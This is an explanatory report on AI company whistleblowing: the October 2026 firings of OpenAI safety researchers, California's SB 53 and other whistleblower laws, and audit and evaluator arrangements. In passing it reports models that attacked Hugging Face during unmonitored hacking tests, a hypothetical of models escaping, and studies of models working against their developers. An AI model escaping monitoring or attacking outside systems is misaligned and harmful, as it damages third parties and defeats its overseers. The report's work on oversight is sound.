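- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away shares as punishment for it
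- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide when the other processes had failed. The signatories argued that someone outside management has to be able to decide this, since the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.

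OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that the company pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and to a new Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. These measures met only part of the second request, because the signatories also wanted the channel to reach regulators and outside experts. DeepMind did not immediately comment.

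### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak studied whether people can follow a model's written reasoning well enough to catch misbehaviour, a property known as monitorability. He was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni tested models for misalignment and worked on the same investigation. Wang helped lead the writing of safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. She also coined the term "pacing", which was later used in the July staff letter. The letter's signatories included 394 OpenAI employees.

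The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should not build models that can reason at length without writing down their steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

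Korbak argued that METR would get too little access for its investigation. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked several employees, including these three, to attend interviews. The investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages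 automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three deny ever giving any to anyone outside the company.

Each of the three heard a different reason. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, quotes Korbak as saying that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and that he got no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said a manager told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the IT department to remove her access to that inbox, which she had once needed for recruiting, and that she opened one sensitive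 message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the way they were fired had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve monitorability, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Balesni called the firing "pretextual" on X. Korbak wrote there that he believed OpenAI had fired him because he had warned about monitorability for months, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

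OpenAI answered on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reproduces. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with the letter's points on monitorability and outside assessors. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with METR.

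### What OpenAI has not explained

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke, and the three say it hasn't told them in writing either. The lack of detail is especially puzzling in Wang's case, because a spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the email access itself. She also said that Signal was not an approved app, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. A company may have good legal reasons to say little about former employees, but these three have invited OpenAI to write to them directly.

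The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. Both could be right if OpenAI already had a rule against sharing secrets but had not settled what an outside investigator was allowed to see.

OpenAI probably does not fire people merely for criticising it. Hundreds of its employees signed the July letter. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had posted before his dismissal that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and happy that he was allowed to say so. Korbak and Balesni stood out for how closely they worked with outsiders, which they say is the reason OpenAI gave for firing them. The narrower charge that OpenAI punished them for helping outside safety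 groups is therefore more plausible, but it depends on whether they passed on anything secret.

The best way to test whether OpenAI's explanation is a pretext would be to check how it treated other staff who had done the same things. Its explanation would look weak if colleagues who never argued about monitorability also used disappearing messages with outside partners and kept their jobs. The researchers' explanation would look weak if OpenAI can show a message containing a secret.

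On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three employees it fired had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising concerns. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives about unmonitored tests.

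So far, OpenAI has kept working with METR, though one of the researchers' fears was that it would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see some internal systems and talk to the staff responsible for them.

The terms limit what assessors can publish from those conversations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes one assessor, Apollo Research, as saying that it can't publish information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. An employee could therefore warn an assessor without the public learning what the warning was.

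### Why colleagues may go quiet anyway

A dismissal can silence colleagues even if the company had a good reason for it, because they have to act without knowing the reason. Suppose an engineer has $1 million in shares that will be lost if the job is, and used to think that raising a concern carried a 0.5% chance of dismissal. The expected cost of speaking was $5,000. After the firings, the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI punished the three for speaking up and that, if so, the real risk is 10%. The chance of dismissal is now

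0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2.4%

and the expected cost is $24,000, nearly five times as high. Yet this engineer thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth.

An engineer who believes OpenAI completely may also become more careful. If three experienced people broke a rule they thought they were following, others can't be sure what the rule allows, and their safest course is to avoid outside researchers altogether. Warnings could then get worse, since showing a problem to an outside expert is one way to find out whether it is real. Aschenbrenner said he was doing much the same when he sent his document out for comment.

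Clear written rules would help with this second problem but not the first. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would praise open debate whether or not it was sincere, so staff will believe the praise only if they see outspoken critics keep their jobs and do well. He adds that OpenAI looked worse after Aschenbrenner reported being told exactly why he was fired, which may have taught the company to explain less.

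It is hard to judge how much the dismissals have silenced staff. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company, but staff who were afraid would be unlikely to confirm it in public.

It is also unclear why OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody can prove the firing was retaliation, and think this in itself serves as a warning to remaining staff.

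### Rewards for building and for caution

Staff have said little in public about whether bonuses and promotions favour people who build models over people who urge caution. They complain more often about resources and influence. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team was "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Without computing power, safety researchers can't run the experiments that would test their suspicions.

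Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI unhappy, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people at the company who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Shares give everyone at a company, including the safety staff, a reason to want launches to go well. An engineer whose warning delays a release may lower the value of their own shares and their colleagues', and the colleagues will know who caused the delay. Kokotajlo risked a fortune to speak, but a company can't count on all its engineers to do the same.

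### Do insiders trust the internal channels?

AI companies don't appear to have published anything like Boeing's 2016 survey of its certifying staff, so the available evidence is indirect. About half of the signatories to the "Right to Warn" letter were anonymous, as were almost a quarter of those on an early list for the July 2026 letter. Fear of an employer is an obvious reason to withhold a name, though there are many others.

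During the investigation that followed Sam Altman's dismissal and return in 2023, OpenAI employees had no confidential way to share information with investigators, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer. The people who were best placed to say whether Altman had misled the board may also have had the most to lose by speaking.

A useful survey would ask staff separately whether they expect to be punished for using a reporting channel and whether they expect anyone to act on what they report. Someone outside the company would have to run it, because otherwise the staff who distrust the company most would be the least likely to answer honestly.

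### California's law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law written for AI company whistleblowers. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw (2026), a developer of the most powerful models may not prevent a "covered employee" from making certain disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules.

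SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, says it is unclear whether this means a small safety team or a large share of the staff, and that a court may have to decide. The law does not protect contractors, whom companies often hire to test models. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group that had supported an early draft of the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that the final version had been "winnowed down" to certain staff and certain threats.

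Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also give covered employees a way to report such dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This gives directors a source of warnings other than the chief executive.

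LawAI points out that anyone covered may use the channel in good faith, but is protected against retaliation only with reasonable cause. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law if the company punished them.

If a case goes to court, the rules on proof favour the employee. The employee must show that a protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have imposed the same punishment without the disclosure. A judge who applied this test to the October dismissals would make OpenAI produce the evidence it has kept private. The researchers, however, would first have to show that they made a protected disclosure. Internal warnings to managers about models that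 can't be monitored might qualify, but conversations with METR would not, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company.

The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for a large developer. An employee who sues can win damages, legal fees and a court order, so a lawsuit is the bigger deterrent.

### A warning the law would miss

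Suppose an engineer at a California AI company discovers that nobody is monitoring its models during hacking tests. The engineer is sure that the models will eventually escape and expects them to cause about $200 million in damage to other companies, but no deaths or injuries. The engineer reports this to the attorney general, and the company fires the engineer for it.

SB 53's protection for warnings about danger would not apply to harm below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, even if that harm were certain. According to FindLaw's copy of the definitions, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. LawAI observes that a warning that 49 people might die would not qualify.

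The engineer would have a much better case if the company had promised this monitoring in the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. Breaking that promise would violate the law, and California protects any employee who reports a violation. So employees have less protection when their company promises less in its framework.

### European rules and the federal bills

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI thinks protecting relatives would matter in the San Francisco area because spouses there often both work in AI. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of that Act, and has applied in full since 2 August 2026. But the directive doesn't protect reports of dangers that break no law, and a researcher employed in California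 may not be able to rely on it.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, and would not require a minimum number of deaths. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

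| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, as applied to the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Still a bill |
| People protected | Staff who handle the risk of critical incidents, and any employee who reports a violation of law | Employees, contractors, job applicants, relatives and others | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Warnings protected | Catastrophic risks and violations of law | Breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law and failures to respond to a specific danger |
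| Internal channel | Anonymous, at large developers | Confidential, at firms with at least 50 workers | Protects internal reports |

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That route became harder when the Senate failed, in a 50 to 46 vote, to bring its version of the bill to the floor. In September the watchdog group POGO (2026) expected that the two chambers might negotiate from the committee's text instead. A third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, includes whistleblower protections but would also override state rules on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026).

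The engineer in the example would probably be better protected under Grassley's bill than under SB 53, since $200 million of damage from escaped models could well count as a specific danger to the public. Sayidali and colleagues similarly write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face incident and told the government.

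## What helps warnings reach leaders and change decisions?

Legal protection makes it less risky to give a warning. The warning can still fail to reach leaders, or leaders can give it too little weight or overrule it. Organisations have tried other measures against each of these failures, but researchers have tested few of them against a comparison group, and most of those tests were in hospitals.

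### Executives who visit the front line

Leaders who visit the people operating a safety control can hear their concerns directly, without managers softening them first. Staff may also raise concerns in person that they would not have written down.

Anita Tucker and Sara Singer tested this idea in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (2015). They randomly chose hospitals to run an 18-month programme in 56 work areas. Senior managers watched staff at work, asked what needed fixing and were meant to help fix it. On average, the programme made performance worse, as measured by surveys of nurses.

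Tucker and Singer's explanation is that a manager's presence helps only if it gets problems solved. Work areas that started with easy problems did better, probably because staff saw more problems being acted on. Areas that prioritized the problems most worth solving did not improve. Making a senior manager responsible for getting each problem resolved also helped. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers did not assign the approaches at random.

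When an executive's visit produces a long list of problems but few repairs, staff have more evidence that speaking up is futile. In the earlier example, an employee valued a fix at 100 and put the expected harm to themselves from raising the problem at 20. If staff name 20 problems during the visit and see two fixed, they may put the chance of success at 10%. The expected benefit is then 10, which is less than the expected harm, so this employee will keep quiet next time.

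An executive who starts with easy problems could earn the staff's trust by replacing a broken lamp and still leave the worst fault, such as an unreliable monitor, in place. The surveys also recorded opinions rather than faults, so talking about problems for 18 months could lower nurses' ratings even on a ward that had become safer.

### Confidential reports

Some people will report a fault only if their employer can't identify them. Aviation has the best-known scheme for reporting this way. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their approach instructions. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

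The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots had reason to distrust it because the FAA also punishes them, so NASA began receiving the reports instead in 1976. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing anything. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have since sent in more than two million reports.

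The scheme clearly gets people to report problems. Its effect on accidents is harder to establish, because flying became much safer over the same decades for many other reasons, and no comparable country went without such a scheme for long. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't report it.

Confidentiality would be harder to provide at an AI company. Thousands of pilots fly the same approach, but perhaps five people know how a particular monitor works. Their managers could guess who wrote a report from its contents, even if it came through the anonymous channel that California requires large developers to offer.

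Some statistical evidence on company hotlines comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), in which Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used records of more than a million reports from NAVEX Global, a company that runs these systems for other firms. Companies whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid out less. In an early summary of the work, companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over three years and about 20% lower settlements.

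If the number of reports simply reflected the amount of wrongdoing, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits, not fewer. But the study can't show that the reports prevented lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people less reason to sue, and all the companies studied had chosen to buy a reporting system. Hotlines also carry many complaints about colleagues' behaviour, so a link with lawsuits is weak evidence about broken safety controls.

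### Engineers who answer to someone else

An independent reporting line lets engineers raise a warning without going through the managers whose schedule it threatens. In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Before Challenger's last flight, the manager who had imposed a launch constraint waived it himself six times. Under the board's proposal, he would have needed the consent of engineers outside his programme.

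After the Columbia accident, NASA set up a technical authority independent of its project managers. The Return to Flight Task Group, which checked NASA's response to the accident, accepted the plan for the authority in 2005. Seven members of the group added that NASA's managers still could not judge accurately how much risk they were taking. NASA reorganised the authority in 2006. Engineering, safety and health now each have a reporting line to a chief official at headquarters, separate from project management.

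A dispute in June 2006 tested the new arrangement. Foam was still a worry, and both the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded a "no-go" for the next launch. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, launched on 4 July anyway. He accepted that the shuttle might be damaged but argued that the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, partly for the same reason, and the shuttle returned safely.

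Unlike in 1986 and 2003, the warning reached the top in full. Griffin then overruled it openly and explained why. An independent reporting line can't prevent a leader from overruling a warning, but it did leave a record of who had objected and who had accepted the risk.

The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, which is weak evidence that NASA had become better at handling warnings. At the historical rate of one loss in 68 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 72%. NASA had also changed the external tank and begun inspecting the shuttle's heat shield in orbit, which may have made the flights safer.

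A later case suggests that the authority did not permanently solve the problem. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster failures while carrying two astronauts to the space station. NASA's managers acted on engineers' doubts and brought the capsule home without its crew. But NASA's own investigation, published in February 2026, criticised leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware. It found that the wish to keep a second company able to carry astronauts had influenced decisions.

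### Who may stop the work

An engineer with the authority to stop the work doesn't have to persuade a leader, so the warning can't be filtered on its way up or discounted when it arrives. This only works if the engineer notices the danger and is willing to act.

Nurses at Johns Hopkins Hospital have used such authority to prevent infections. Doctors inserting a catheter into a large vein were supposed to follow a short list of steps, and nurses watched and stopped any doctor who skipped one (Berenholtz and colleagues, 2004). The nurses had to intervene in about a third of the first 38 insertions. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported on a similar programme in more than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

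The Michigan programme combined the nurses' authority with a checklist, better-stocked carts and regular feedback, so nobody can say how much the authority contributed. It also had no control group. When England copied the programme, infections fell sharply there too, but they fell at about the same rate in hospitals that had not yet joined.

Stopping a catheter insertion delays it by a few minutes, and the nurse has a rule that specifies exactly what to look for. Deciding when to stop work is harder on an oil rig. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had the authority to stop any job they thought unsafe. On 20 April 2010, a pressure test gave readings that should have worried the crew, but they accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. The well blew out that evening, and 11 people died. The authority to stop work didn't help because the crew had convinced themselves they weren't in danger.

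### Rules that need no persuading

The most direct remedy for discounting warnings is for a company to decide what will trigger a stop before anyone has a launch date to defend. Leaders then weigh the evidence once, when they write the rule, instead of each time an engineer raises a warning. OpenAI, for example, has a rule that staff should pause an activity when they can't clear a severe alert within 30 minutes.

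Half an hour of checking can prevent most needless stops. In the earlier example, 40 of the 230 warnings concern broken controls, so a company that stopped for every warning would stop needlessly 190 times. If staff can clear 90% of the false warnings in half an hour and never clear a true one by mistake, the company stops 59 times, 40 of them for a real problem. But if people eager to resume also clear a quarter of the true warnings, ten broken controls stay in use with an official finding that they are fine.

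OpenAI applied another of its rules on 7 August 2026, when it concluded that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company was already monitoring training and tests, and it then began monitoring all internal use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work requires. The company also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Nothing in its statement indicates that a written rule required the two-week stop, so its leaders may simply have decided on it after a bad month.

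Rules also fail when someone can waive or rewrite them. The launch constraint on Challenger's boosters was waived. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its safety policy, which the people it was supposed to restrain had the power to remove. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* (2026) noted that news broke the same day that the US defence secretary was pressing the company for unrestricted military use of Claude, though the timing doesn't prove that the pressure caused the change.

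### Auditors with a line to the board

Most large listed companies have internal auditors, employees or contractors who check the organisation's controls and report to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out what this would involve at an AI company. Auditors could examine three things:

- the model, for example whether the tests for dangerous abilities measure what they are supposed to
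- the systems around it, such as access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response
- the way the company makes decisions, including who can block a release, who can override that person and how staff escalate a problem

Checks on decision-making last longer and cost less than checks on a model, which go out of date fastest and need scarce experts. Gomez and colleagues would let a company choose among the checks to suit its risks, with a chief auditor on staff and outside specialists where necessary.

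The systems audit is the most likely to catch faults that nobody has noticed. An auditor who sent a forbidden request through the contractor platforms at Anthropic would have found that the bioweapon classifiers were off. They were off for about 11 months, so an annual audit might have come just before the fault appeared and missed most of it, while quarterly audits would have had at least three chances to catch it. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, which also suggests that yearly audits are too infrequent.

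An auditor reviewing decision-making at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 could easily have asked who had the authority to pause a hacking test. The company later promised to clarify this, which suggests that the answer was not obvious.

Gomez and colleagues propose a design but report no results from an AI company. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Experiments suggest that managers take a warning more seriously when the messenger's job is to report bad news, which favours auditors. Yet all 11 Dutch warnings that managers resisted came from internal auditors, and several of them got results only when they reached people higher up.

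### Auditors from outside

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent firms check AI companies, much as accountants check their books. They point out that a reader of a company's published results can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld the bad ones. An auditor could check those results against internal records and private interviews with staff.

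Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly judges particular systems. At the second, the auditor sees more secret information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the organisation as a whole. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say nobody yet knows how.

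Audits can become outdated within days, so the proposal would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically when they no longer hold. To keep auditors honest, companies would have to disclose financial ties to them, and standard contracts would stop companies from choosing a firm for its leniency. Boards and executives would receive the full report even if the public got an edited one. This would give directors an independent check on the chief executive's account, which OpenAI's former board lacked.

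The proposal has more than 40 co-authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which OpenAI has since brought in as assessors. These organisations know assessment work better than almost anyone, but they would also gain from more demand for it.

### What the companies had committed to

Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

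The median score for governance, including audit and board oversight, was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and only three others scored above zero. Many frameworks did not make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

They were also weak as rules set in advance. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and no company scored as high as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Companies also weakened some commitments between versions without explaining why.

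A low score doesn't prove that a company lacks the control, because Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies promise in their documents. A firm could have excellent auditors that it doesn't mention, or ignore the auditors it promises. Scoring also involves judgement, and standards from nuclear power may require things that nobody yet knows how to do with AI. That is a weaker excuse for low governance scores. A company that copied the best practice any of the 12 had adopted on each governance criterion would score 75%, so the companies already know how to do most of what those criteria require.

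### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's central Preparedness team judged whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports both accounts and notes that they agree on the new arrangement. Senior staff in existing teams now handle biological risk, hacking and AI self-improvement separately, and all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI self-improvement.

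The change could help, because specialists who sit with the engineers may see a fault sooner, and warnings sent to a central office can be filed and forgotten. But specialists who work inside the teams building a model may depend on those teams' managers for their career prospects. Someone also has to combine their separate findings. OpenAI's problem before the Hugging Face incident was that three groups each held one warning sign. The new arrangement leaves the job of combining such signs to Jain and whoever works directly for her.

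The Next Web counts this as the third safety team that OpenAI has broken up, after superalignment and one that studied readiness for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI still slowed Astra in August and held back Astra's successor in September, so the reorganisation did not stop it from acting on test results. The company has not said who made the August decision, which makes it hard to judge whether an independent safety reporting line played any part.

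### Assessors with a desk in the building

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman then promised the same. Their companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to working with independent assessors. These assessors can find warnings that never reached a company's leaders and can tell the public about warnings the leaders did receive.

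The terms given to outside evaluators differ a good deal, and METR got the fullest access, from Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that both companies had earlier sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic softened its position during the talks.

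| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | About the same as the company's risk assessors, but no customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Selected models, training records and monitoring; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Selected models, test results and safety documents; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
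| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI can redact secrets but not unwelcome findings | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to tell readers what it could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) likewise sets out the conditions its staff will work under. These rights are useful because they at least let readers see where the gaps are.

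Critics thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. She said that staff interviews show assessors what they have missed. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

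The rule about unapproved employees matters more than the missing chat logs because assessors need to hear from engineers whose managers have dismissed their warnings, and under these terms OpenAI would learn of the contact first. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR's work at OpenAI covers one large training run, and Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

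Another concern is who pays the evaluators. METR takes no money from AI companies. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic does pay its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said the money should eventually come from a shared fund or the government. More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies and no payment that depends on their findings.

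So far, only METR's arrangement with Anthropic has produced a major report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, estimates how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list what Anthropic had redacted. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold. The report may have prompted the declaration, or Anthropic may have been going to make it anyway.

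### A leader who has the facts and goes ahead

Visits, hotlines, separate reporting lines and audits all keep leaders better informed. But they don't stop a leader who believes a warning and decides to proceed anyway, as Griffin did in 2006 and OpenAI's executives seem to have done with the two employees' emails.

Leaders with perfect information can still make a selfish decision. Suppose a fault has a 17% chance of occurring and would cause $500 million in losses, and a precaution would cost $50 million. The precaution prevents an average loss of about $85 million across everyone affected, so it is well worth taking. But if four-fifths of the harm would fall on other people, the company's own expected loss is only about $17 million. Leaders who count only that loss will decline the precaution, and better evidence won't change their minds unless it puts the chance of a fault above 50%.

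One way to make warnings change decisions is to give someone other than the company's leaders the power to stop work. OpenAI did this on paper in September 2024, when it made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* (2024) reports that the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. However, this power covers only releases, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. A board's formal powers can also be weaker than they look. OpenAI's directors used their power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within five days.

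Another way to change the decision is to make going ahead more expensive. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each breach of its own safety framework. In the example, the company saves $50 million by skipping the precaution, and a $1 million fine would only reduce that to $49 million. Making the company pay for all the harm would change the decision.

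In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, and the case may test how much liability an AI company faces. According to ITPro, Bonta described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture of putting growth and speed ahead of safety.
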